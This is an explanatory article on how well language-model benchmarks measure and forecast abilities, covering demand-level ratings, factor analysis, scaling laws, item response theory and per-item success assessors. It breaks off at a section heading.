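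None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. Only five were sensitive to any of the abilities they were designed to measure, and six were not sensitive to any of the 18 scales. GPT-4o scored above 95% on four of those six, including a set of date calculations.

MedCalcBench is a set of medical calculations meant to test whether a model knows the right formula, can find the relevant facts about the patient and can do the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues translated these aims into three scales, which were quantitative reasoning, knowledge of the formal sciences and knowledge of the natural sciences. MedCalcBench was not sensitive to any of them. It was sensitive only to attention and scanning, the ability to find what matters in a mass of information. A model that does badly on MedCalcBench may therefore be able to do the calculations but have missed a number in a long patient record.

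The verdict is unnecessarily harsh, since finding the relevant facts about the patient was one of the designers' three aims and arguably counts as attention and scanning. It also depends on the thresholds. MedCalcBench's mean on that scale was 2.0, exactly the minimum, so under a slightly stricter rule it would not have counted as sensitive to anything.

A benchmark that fails these criteria can still forecast well. A hospital that wants a model to read long records and calculate doses may find MedCalcBench a good guide, because the work requires the same mixture of abilities. The benchmark would probably be less useful to a hospital where nurses type the numbers into a form. Demand levels give a reason to expect this difference, but they can't show how large it will be.

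Specificity may also be an unrealistic standard for hard questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write reasoning items at level 4 or 5 without also raising other demands. In their collection, the demands for abstract thinking and logical reasoning correlate above 0.8. Bean and colleagues' approach of testing the unwanted skills separately and adjusting the scores may be more practical than trying to write items that test only the intended skill.

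### What happens when benchmarks are combined

Combining benchmarks can fix a lack of sensitivity. Suppose one maths test has 50 items at level 1 for quantitative reasoning and another has 50 at level 4. Each test has a standard deviation of 0, so neither is sensitive. Combined, they have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes the combined test easily sensitive enough. Zhou and colleagues found that sensitivity also improved when they treated their 20 benchmarks as one large battery.

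But suppose the harder maths items are physics problems at level 4 for natural science, and the easy ones require no science. The combined test has a mean of 2 for natural science and fails on specificity. A model that scores 50% may be unable to do harder maths, or it may not know the physics. Adding more benchmarks adds more possible explanations, and Zhou and colleagues name BIG-bench as a case where the problem is worse.

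The problem is more the aggregate score than the collection of items. An evaluator who has demand levels and results for each item can select, from any benchmark, items that require a lot of quantitative reasoning but little science. A large battery helps because it is more likely to contain such items. Zhou and colleagues also use the demand levels to profile models' abilities and predict their success on individual items.

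### Twenty "reasoning" benchmarks

Researchers have used benchmark results to argue both that language models can reason and that they can't. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues try to resolve this disagreement by rating 20 sets of questions that other researchers had used as evidence. The table shows four of these sets and one model's accuracy on each. The model is a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

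| Benchmark | Typical demand levels for reasoning | Main knowledge required | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 to 2 | Elementary maths | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 3, with some 4 | Advanced maths | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 3 | Expert science | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Mostly 4 | Advanced maths | 13.3% |

The demand levels make the results compatible, since they suggest that the model can handle reasoning up to about level 3 and often fails at level 4. Someone who saw only one row might conclude from the first that the model reasons very well, or from the last that it hardly reasons at all. The levels also help to explain why the model did slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, although GPQA requires somewhat less reasoning. GPQA's questions on biology, physics and chemistry require much more scientific knowledge.

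In many of the other sets, too, researchers had usually based positive claims on items with low or middling demands for reasoning. SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, was mostly at level 1 for reasoning, and MATH500 was at levels 2 and 3. GPQA Diamond, a selection from GPQA, is harder than the full set because it requires more knowledge, but its demands for reasoning are slightly lower. Most items in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which Kazemi and colleagues designed to push the limits of reasoning, were at levels 3 and 4. Zhou and colleagues attribute its extra difficulty mainly to length, unfamiliarity and breadth.

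Some negative claims are better supported. The six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad were at levels 4 and 5 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and expert judges marked the full written proofs. Low scores on these problems reflected difficulty with advanced reasoning, at least for the models of the time.

Zhou and colleagues are more critical of *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper. The paper tested models on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles were large enough, and the paper took this as a sign that the models were not really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that the larger puzzles mainly required more steps. A Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs takes at least 1,023 moves, and one with 12 discs takes at least 4,095. A model that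 gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete the 10-disc puzzle without a mistake 36% of the time and the 12-disc puzzle 2% of the time.

This explanation depends on treating volume as separate from reasoning, but someone else might consider keeping track of a plan through a thousand steps part of good reasoning. The rubrics contain many decisions of this kind. They grew out of an earlier list of abilities that drew on research into human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and Zhou and colleagues expect to revise it. With a different list, the same puzzle could count as a pure test of reasoning.

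Researchers can also fit an explanation to the results after the fact, because at least one of the 18 scales will usually rise when accuracy falls. The explanation for OlymMATH is more convincing than most because the two sets clearly differ in how much reasoning they demand and are similar in most other respects. A stronger test would be to predict from the ratings alone which items a model will fail, before testing it.

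### Which kinds of work the questions cover

A benchmark could be sensitive and specific and still test tasks that few of its users do. One way to check this for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using a website, is to compare benchmarks with people's jobs. *AI Agents for Human Work*, a research project's website, reports that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other work.

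A newsletter article, *toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, describes what appears to be the same study. The researchers compared more than 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks with two classifications based on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. One covers 5,806 kinds of computer-based work activity, and the other covers 41 skills. The researchers then looked up how many people work in each occupation and what they earn.

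Employment is only one possible standard for choosing benchmark tasks. A company choosing a coding assistant has good reason to want a benchmark full of programming, and the number of people in a job is a poor guide to how much of it they would hand to an agent. But the imbalance between benchmark tasks and employment matters for anyone who uses an average over agent benchmarks to measure how well AI can do office work in general.

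Some organisations working to fill these gaps have a financial interest in them. Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* presents its APEX benchmarks as a measure of AI's effect on professional work. Mercor also supplies AI developers with human experts who help train their models, so it stands to gain if tests show that models still have much to learn about other professions.

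A map of the tasks that benchmarks cover, like a list of demand levels, can't show how closely performance on one kind of task follows performance on another. It can show that no benchmark includes insurance claims, but not whether an agent that is good at programming would handle them just as well or far worse. To find that out, researchers need the scores of many models on both kinds of task.

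## What scores across many models reveal and forecast

A model that does well on one task usually does well on others. Kearns compared 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means both tasks rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about recalling the attributes of objects in a list, but only 0.11 between a sports task and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

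These correlations are the main reason to think that a benchmark suite can forecast results on other tasks. Researchers use them to look for the abilities behind the scores and to estimate how a model would score on tasks it hasn't been tested on.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains correlations between many scores in terms of a few unobserved quantities, called latent factors. Here are invented scores for three large models and three small ones.

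| Model | Arithmetic | Algebra | History | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (large) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Q (large) | 70 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| R (large) | 60 | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| S (small) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| T (small) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| U (small) | 20 | 10 | 40 | 45 |

Two factors are enough to reproduce the whole table. The general factor is +20 for each large model and −20 for each small one, and it moves all four scores in the same direction. The maths factor is +10 for P and S, 0 for Q and T, and −10 for R and U. It raises a model's scores in arithmetic and algebra and lowers its scores in history and geography. Each score is then

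score = task average + (loading × general factor) + (loading × maths factor) + error

A loading is a factor's weight in a task. The general factor has a loading of 1 in every task. The maths factor has a loading of 1 in arithmetic and algebra and −1 in history and geography. The average in geography is 55, so P should score 55 + 20 − 10 = 65, as it does. The errors are all zero in this example, but with real scores they include the effects of quirks in particular tests, such as a confusing answer format.

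The same sums can forecast scores on tests a model hasn't taken. Suppose a seventh model scores 75 in arithmetic and 65 in history, which are 25 and 15 points above average. Its general factor must be 20 and its maths factor 5, so the forecasts are 65 in algebra and 70 in geography.

The factors depend on which models are in the table. The general factor accounts for 86% of the variation among the six models, and the correlation between arithmetic and history is 0.71. But among the three large models that correlation is −1, because those better at arithmetic are worse at history. An analyst with only the large models would find no general factor.

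In factor analysis, researchers also have to name the factors themselves. "General ability" is a natural name for the first factor here, but "size" would fit just as well.

### One factor or three

Two early studies seemed to disagree about how many factors lie behind language models' scores. As Kearns recounts, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 34 HELM tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most variation in scores and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The three factors did not fit the scores well by the usual standards of social science, which Burnell, Hao and colleagues attributed to the small number of models.

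Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They first tried to group the tasks by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but this grouping did not fit the scores. A simpler structure did fit, with one general factor behind every task, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

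The sample of models probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also used different tasks and methods. Twenty-nine models are very few for separating three factors. The leaderboard has many more, but Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, point out that most are adaptations of a small set of base models. Adaptations of the same model are not independent tests of which abilities go together.

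Unlike people, language models also don't form a stable population to sample from. Companies may release only the models that do well in their internal tests, and new models soon replace old ones. An analysis of models from 2022 may not apply to models from 2026.

Krumdick and colleagues built their own dataset of 65 models from 26 organisations. One factor explained almost 70% of the variation, and a standard statistical check supported up to three factors. The early disagreement may therefore be partly about whether to count the small factors. Small factors still matter to someone with a specialised task, as the maths factor would to someone choosing between P and R.

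### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the amount of computation or data used to train it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed observational scaling laws, which start from benchmark scores instead. Kearns describes the method's three steps.

1. Take the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks, and reduce each model's scores to three numbers. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, chooses the three weighted sums that preserve the most variation. The first preserved about 80% of it, and all three together preserved 96.7%.
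2. Use the weaker models to fit a curve that relates these three numbers to scores on some other task.
3. Extend the curve to forecast how the stronger models will do on that task.

The curve is S-shaped because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. As a model's three numbers improve steadily, its score on a hard task may stay near zero, then climb quickly and level off. This may be why the method could forecast some abilities that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning they seemed to appear suddenly in large models. The method was also more accurate than scaling laws that used only size or computation.

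The method assumes that each family of models converts computation into ability at its own rate. This is consistent with HELM, which reports that size predicts accuracy well within a family but poorly across families. Benchmark scores can be compared across families because they reflect what a developer achieved with the computation.

### Ability or size

Kearns suspected that the large general factor in these studies mostly reflected model size. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could explain, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the tendency for models to do well or badly across tasks, but much of it remains. Some of the remainder may reflect differences in training data and computation, which the number of parameters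 does not capture.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several latent factors, and those factors influence its scores through an S-shaped curve. An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores attributed 72% of the variation shared across tasks to one factor, whereas the three largest factors in Kearns's model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

The S-shaped curve, not the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns used the curve without the adjustment, the split was nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This counts against the idea that the dominant factor was really size. All three factors in the full model also still rose with size. An analyst's choice between a straight line and a curve can evidently change how many abilities the models appear to have.

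Kearns also tested how well the factors forecast scores on held-out tasks. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the factors from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to relate the factors to the held-out task, and then forecast the scores of the top 20% on that task.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.561 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
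| Kearns's model | 1.156 |

These are squared errors on a stretched scale, so they don't translate directly into percentage points. Both methods that use benchmark scores did far better than size alone. The difference between these two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about sequences of events.

Kearns describes the held-out tasks as out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in source or kind from the data behind the forecast. That description is generous, because the tasks all come from BIG-Bench Hard. But the forecasts did have to extend to stronger models than any in the fitted data, which is arguably the harder part of the test.

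### Forecasting scores on BIG-bench

Ye and colleagues forecast scores more directly, by training a small neural network to predict each BIG-bench score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. Their data covered 51 models from six families on 313 tasks, counting subtasks separately. The network accounted for 86% of the variation in scores when they held out whole families and whole tasks together.

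Much of that 86% is easy to achieve. A simple baseline takes the average of all scores, then adds one amount for the model's general ability and another for how easy the task is. It accounted for 62% of the variation in the same test without any information about which models suit which tasks.

The neural network was much better than the baseline at predicting the level of a score, but hardly better at predicting which of two results within a task would be higher. Its average rank correlation on the held-out combinations was 0.42, on a measure that compares results in pairs. Ignoring ties, this means that it put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 69% for the baseline and 50% for guessing.

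Forecasts for larger models were even less reliable. When Ye and colleagues held out the largest GPT-3 model, the network accounted for 70% of the variation in its scores. For PaLM 535B, a Google model far larger than most of the others, the figure was 15%, rising to 68% once the network was given a tenth of PaLM's results. The network's forecasts were often too high, and some included sudden improvements that never happened.

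Ye and colleagues also looked for a small set of tasks that could forecast scores on the rest of BIG-bench. The 24 tasks (by their count) in BIG-Bench Hard forecast those scores less accurately than randomly chosen tasks did. Sixteen random tasks were enough to match BIG-Bench Hard, as were eight tasks picked by trying 5,000 random combinations.

In one case, BIG-Bench Hard led to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. GPT-3 Large beat a two-billion-parameter Google model on 30% of all the tasks, lost on 14%, and tied on the rest. In forecasts from BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-3 Large won on 10% and lost on 20%. In forecasts from a better selection of 24 tasks, it won on 25% and lost on 19%.

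Ye and colleagues note that BIG-Bench Hard was not designed for this purpose. Its tasks are all hard, and a task on which nearly every model does badly reveals little about how the models differ. The best selections were varied, with few similar tasks. Someone who wants to forecast results on new tasks should probably choose a varied set of tasks, even if some are easy.

### Item response theory

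The methods so far start from average scores. Item response theory (IRT) starts from individual items, and treats success as a matter of the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Psychologists developed it for testing people. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 1 has a(θ − d) = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance.

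Some versions also allow for guessing. If the item has four options, every model has at least a 25% chance of answering correctly, and the stronger model's chance rises to 25% + (75% × 73%) ≈ 80%. To forecast a model's average score on a task, an evaluator averages its chances across all the items.

IRT also helps an evaluator choose the next question. In the version without guessing, the information an answer gives about a model's ability is a² × p × (1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is greatest when p is 50%. With a discrimination of 2, it is 1.00 at a 50% chance and 0.19 at a 95% chance. An adaptive test therefore gives the model an informative question, updates the estimate of its ability, and uses the new estimate to choose the next question, so strong models soon get harder questions than weak ones.

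### Sixteen questions and 112 tasks

Krumdick and colleagues used adaptive testing to forecast average scores on many tasks. Their dataset contains the answers of all 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. They estimated three abilities for each model instead of one, including a general ability that counts on every item.

1. Use the answers of 55 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item, and how much it depends on each ability.
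2. Give one of the other ten models 16 items from a pool of 16 tasks. Choose each item to reduce the uncertainty of the forecasts as much as possible.
3. Estimate the model's abilities from its 16 answers, and forecast its average on 112 other tasks.
4. Compare each forecast with the model's actual average on 128 items from that task.

They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models. On average, the forecasts were off by less than 7 percentage points when the model answered 16 items and by less than 6 points when it answered 128.

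This is a remarkable result for so few questions, especially because part of the error comes from chance and no forecasting method could avoid it. If a model's true success rate on a task is 70%, its average on 128 items will typically differ from 70% by about 3 points, depending on which items are drawn.

Adaptive testing can also save a lot of money. Running GPT-4o on an item about faulty tables in BIG-Bench Extra Hard costs 60 times as much as running it on an MMLU question about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues considered cost when choosing items, the number of tokens a model had to read and write to reach an average error of 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000.

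The simplest comparison method forecasts a new model's score on a held-out task as the average score of the 55 earlier models, ignoring the new model's answers. IRT with three abilities did better than this. Linear regression, which learns a separate formula for each held-out task from the earlier models' answers, was a stronger competitor. It did best when all the questions came from a single task, and it overtook IRT when the new model answered about a thousand questions. IRT with one ability did about as well as IRT with three on up to 32 questions, if the evaluator chose them in advance.

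Krumdick and colleagues report exact forecast errors for an easier problem, in which the model answers a few items from a task and the method predicts its average score on the rest.

| Method | Error after 2 items | After 16 items | After 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models' average, adjusted for the new model's answers | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Linear regression | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| IRT with one ability | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
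| IRT with three abilities | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The more complex methods help most when few answers are available. By 128 items, the difference between the best method and the worst is less than one point. Within a single task, estimating three abilities instead of one also helps little. The extra abilities are more useful for forecasting results on other tasks, especially when the questions come from many sources.

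Forecasts from 16 items were least accurate for a small model that specialises in mathematics. This makes sense, because a method that relies heavily on general ability tends to forecast poorly for a model with an unusual mix of strengths.

The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In a small trial with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, forecasts were about as accurate with reasoning turned on as with it off. Most of the items are short questions with clear answers, so the results may not extend to long conversations or work that takes many steps.

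### What "held out" means

Krumdick and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, made forecasts only for tasks that other models had already taken. The 55 earlier models had answered every item in all 112 held-out tasks, so the tasks were new only to the models whose scores Krumdick and colleagues were forecasting.

In the example with invented scores, forecasting the seventh model's geography score required the average geography score and the loadings of the two factors, all of which came from the six earlier models. A new test of music theory would have no average or loadings, so the formula could not produce a forecast.

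These methods are therefore most useful for reducing the work of testing a new model on established benchmarks. They are much less useful to a hospital that has just written its own set of dosing problems. The hospital could run several older models on the problems first, but it would be simpler to test the new model directly.

Much of the newer research has the same limitation. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) identifies two main kinds of benchmark prediction: estimating a score from fewer answers and filling in missing scores in a table of models and tasks. Its method does both, using responses from previously tested models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in missing scores for 133 benchmarks and examines whether errors are larger for benchmarks with few results or few similar benchmarks. *ModelLens* (2026) ranks models for a given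 task without running any of them on it, but learns to do so from leaderboard records.

### Forecasting from a description

A method for forecasting results on a task that no model has taken has to work from the content of the task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a written description is enough. They collected 2,290 scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had received in published papers. For each score, a language model described the task, the data, the scoring and the prompt, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. Other language models then forecast the score from this description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

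| Forecaster | Average error, 2023–2024 papers | Average error, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time (the average score) | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of tasks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, an open model | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's forecasts had about a third less error than a constant guess. It can't have memorized all the scores, because its error was almost the same on the 2025 results, which appeared after its training data ended. Its forecasts were also nearly as accurate for datasets introduced in the paper that reported the score (an average error of 15.1 points) as for established ones (14.7).

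An error of 15 points is still large. If the forecast is 60%, the true score could easily be 45% or 75%, which might be the difference between a useless product and a useful one. The scores and tasks differ from those in Krumdick and colleagues' study, so the two error rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that results from earlier models are much more useful for forecasting than a description is.

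People found the forecasts difficult too. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the same score every time, and GPT-5 did better than the students. The comparison is rough because it rests on only seven people and 140 predictions.

GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of a dataset would be harder for the same model under the same conditions. It was right well over half the time, and more often when the actual difference was large. Park and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to decide which benchmarks are worth building, but do not propose replacing testing with them.

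Results may be worse in ordinary use. The task descriptions usually came from people who already knew the scores, so they may hint at a task's difficulty even without any numbers. GPT-5 could also draw on the large amount of information published about GPT-4 and GPT-4o by 2025, while a forecaster would know much less about a model released last week. The study also looks only at how well one model does on different tasks, so it does not show whether descriptions can predict which of two models will do better on a new task.

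### Whether rankings carry over

Someone choosing between models may not need accurate forecast scores, as long as the forecasts put the models in the right order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are good for ranking models, though he has also called them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people, but maintains that rankings often hold up from one dataset to another when the scores do not.

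In the invented scores, for example, all six models score 10 points lower in algebra than in arithmetic, yet the two tests rank them identically.

Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

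This is good evidence about the designs, since all of them were trained on the same data and tested in the same way. But developers train language models on different and often secret data, and one model's training data may include many examples of a kind of problem that is rare in another's.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) shows how much familiarity with a test can affect how language models rank. It compares their rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths word problems. The two rankings differed considerably without practice, but agreed much better after every model had the same kind of practice on each test. Earlier researchers had got a similar result by training models on example problems with answers, which the new method doesn't need.

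This supports Hardt's claim as a claim about models' potential after equal preparation. It is less reassuring for someone who has to use the models as they are, because a model already trained on the right kind of problem is better for that person, and its rank on a related benchmark may not show this.

Model rankings can carry over well between very similar tasks, even when the models have not been equally prepared. *SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers used for searching and sorting. When the models were ranked on how well they identified a text's subject, the rankings from two collections of real texts had a correlation of 0.958. Both rankings agreed less closely with the one from a collection of artificial texts, although the difference could be due to chance. Embedding models do a much narrower job than general language models, so their rankings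 have fewer ways to differ.

The mix of models affects rankings as well as factors. In the invented table, every large model beats every small one in both arithmetic and history, so a ranking from either test reliably guides a choice between large and small. But within each size, the order in history is the reverse of the order in arithmetic. Someone choosing among the large models for a history task would do worse by following the arithmetic ranking than by choosing at random. Most people who consult a leaderboard are choosing among the top models, which differ little in general ability, so specialised strengths matter more.

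*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) provides some evidence that a single ranking hides differences of this kind. It groups head-to-head comparisons between models by language and type of task, and ranks the models separately in each group. In these groups, one model's chance of beating another was close to 0% or 100% much more often than in groups formed at random or by time of day, which suggests that language, task or both affect which model wins. A user who writes in Japanese about technical subjects may therefore be better off with a ranking for that combination, although it will be based on fewer comparisons than the overall one.

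## Forecasting success or failure on a single question

A good ranking helps a user choose a model, but the user must then decide, for each question, whether to rely on the answer, check it or ask a person instead. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other has a better overall record but fails at random. The first may be safer, because a human driver can take over at dusk.

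Unaided, people find it hard to predict a language model's failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge set by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. A benchmark average doesn't help them predict which questions a model will fail, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

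### What AUROC and calibration measure

Here are ten invented forecasts for one model, with the results.

| Item | Forecast chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Right |
| B | 90% | Right |
| C | 85% | Right |
| D | 80% | Wrong |
| E | 70% | Right |
| F | 60% | Right |
| G | 50% | Wrong |
| H | 40% | Right |
| I | 20% | Wrong |
| J | 10% | Wrong |

AUROC is the chance that a predictor rates a random success above a random failure. The six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. In the other four pairs, failure D ranks above successes E, F and H, and failure G ranks above H.

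The model got six of the ten right, so a forecaster who knew only its average would give every item 60%. All 24 pairs would then be ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. Any benchmark average used this way gives the same AUROC, whether 10% or 99%.

To measure calibration, which HELM also reports, an evaluator groups items with similar forecasts and compares each group's average forecast with its success rate. Items A to F have an average forecast of 80% and a success rate of 83%, a gap of about 3 points. Items G to J have an average forecast of 30% and a success rate of 25%, a gap of 5 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 4 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.04. Zhou and colleagues do the same with ten groups, each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1.

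A forecast can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Forecasting 60% for every item gives a calibration error of zero, at least on items like these, but an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every forecast in the table raises the calibration error to 0.30 but leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order stays the same.

Both measures matter when mistakes are costly. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $2. The model should then answer only if its chance of success is at least two in three. Answering all ten items would lose $2. With the forecasts in the table, the model would answer items A to E, get four right and make $2. With the halved forecasts, or with 60% for everything, it would not answer any items, so it would make nothing.

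### How to train an assessor

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates whether a given model will succeed on a given item. To build one, researchers run the model on many items and mark each answer right or wrong. They describe each item by features, such as its words or its demand levels, and train a classifier to predict the mark from those features. They then test the classifier on items left out of training. Once trained, the assessor needs only the question, so it can make a forecast before the model has answered and without the correct answer.

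*100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an early study in which a small language model forecast the results of much larger ones. The forecasts made it possible to reject almost half of the failures before running the larger models, which saved a lot of computation.

In another early success, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo forecast models' results on individual items from more than 100 BIG-bench tasks. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, these forecasts predicted success better than the models' own confidence did, and they worked across models of different sizes. BIG-bench's results therefore contain a good deal of information about which items a model will fail, although its average score contains none.

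However, these early assessors had trouble with new kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the features, which were hard to interpret and often stopped being useful when the task changed. For example, an assessor might learn that questions containing the word "plaintiff" are hard for a model, but this would not help it predict failures on chemistry problems.

### PredictaBoard

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for pairs of models and assessors. Its first version has the results of 41 models on each of 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, and of 38 of those models on each of 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Pacchiardi and colleagues turned each question into numbers in four ways, from counts of short word sequences to OpenAI embeddings, and trained three kinds of classifier on each representation. This produced 12 assessors per model and 492 pairs in all.

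Judging the pairs by forecast quality alone would reward useless models, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. PredictaBoard therefore measures how many questions a model can answer within a given error tolerance. The model answers only the questions whose forecast chance of success is above a threshold, and the evaluator sets that threshold as low as possible while keeping errors within the tolerance.

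In the table of ten invented items, a user who tolerates 20% errors can accept items A to F, because only one of those six answers is wrong. The score is therefore 60%. A user who tolerates 10% can accept only A to C, so the score falls to 30%.

Even on new questions from MMLU-Pro, the benchmark they were trained on, most assessors in PredictaBoard were only slightly better or worse than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could still answer a good share of the questions, which is not surprising because the most accurate model got 75% right without help. The share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at tolerances stricter than 5%.

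Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard. The forecasts got worse, especially in calibration, and the best pairs on one benchmark were not the best on the other. Someone who picks an assessor for its results on familiar questions may therefore pick the wrong one for new tasks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the biggest mistakes of one of the best pairs, which predicted the results of a version of GPT-4o. The questions that the model got wrong after the assessor had rated success likely were short, and many looked easy. The questions it got right after the assessor had rated failure likely were very long and often about law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was behaving oddly and the assessor's estimates were reasonable. But the assessor could also have been using length and subject as rough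 signs of difficulty.

### Forecasts from demand levels

Zhou and colleagues tried to find features that would still be useful on new tasks. They used each item's 18 demand levels and the value for how hard its answer is to guess. The items came from 63 tasks in the 20 benchmarks, and fifteen models answered them. Six of the models were from OpenAI, five were versions of Meta's LLaMA, and four were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for o1, one of the first reasoning models.

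For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained three assessors:

- The **demand-based assessor** takes the 19 numbers for an item and passes them to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.
- The **embedding assessor** also uses a random forest, but its input is the average of GloVe word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words in the question.
- The **fine-tuned assessor** is a version of LLaMA with 8 billion parameters, which reads the full question and has had extra training to predict success or failure.

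They tested the assessors in three increasingly difficult ways. The test items came first from the same tasks as the training items, then from whole tasks held out of training, and finally from whole benchmarks held out of training. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Test | AUROC of the demand-based assessor | Its calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
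| Held-out tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned assessor did about as well as the demand-based one on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on held-out tasks, where the embedding assessor's was 0.74. On held-out benchmarks, both fell much further than the demand-based assessor. They were also less calibrated on familiar tasks, with calibration errors of 0.04 for the fine-tuned assessor and 0.03 for the embedding assessor.

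The demand-based assessor trained in about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned assessor took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. These times exclude producing the demand levels, which requires 18 ratings from GPT-4o for every new question. If a model is cheap to run and its answer is easy to check, it may be simpler to run the model and check. A forecast makes more sense if the ratings can be reused for many models, or if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

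GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also the most predictable of the 15 models tested, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its role as rater does not seem to explain this, because it was still the most predictable when Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings from DeepSeek-V3. The overall results were also nearly the same, at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 in the three tests. With ratings from the small LLaMA model they were a little worse, at 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71.

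### How many scales a forecast needs

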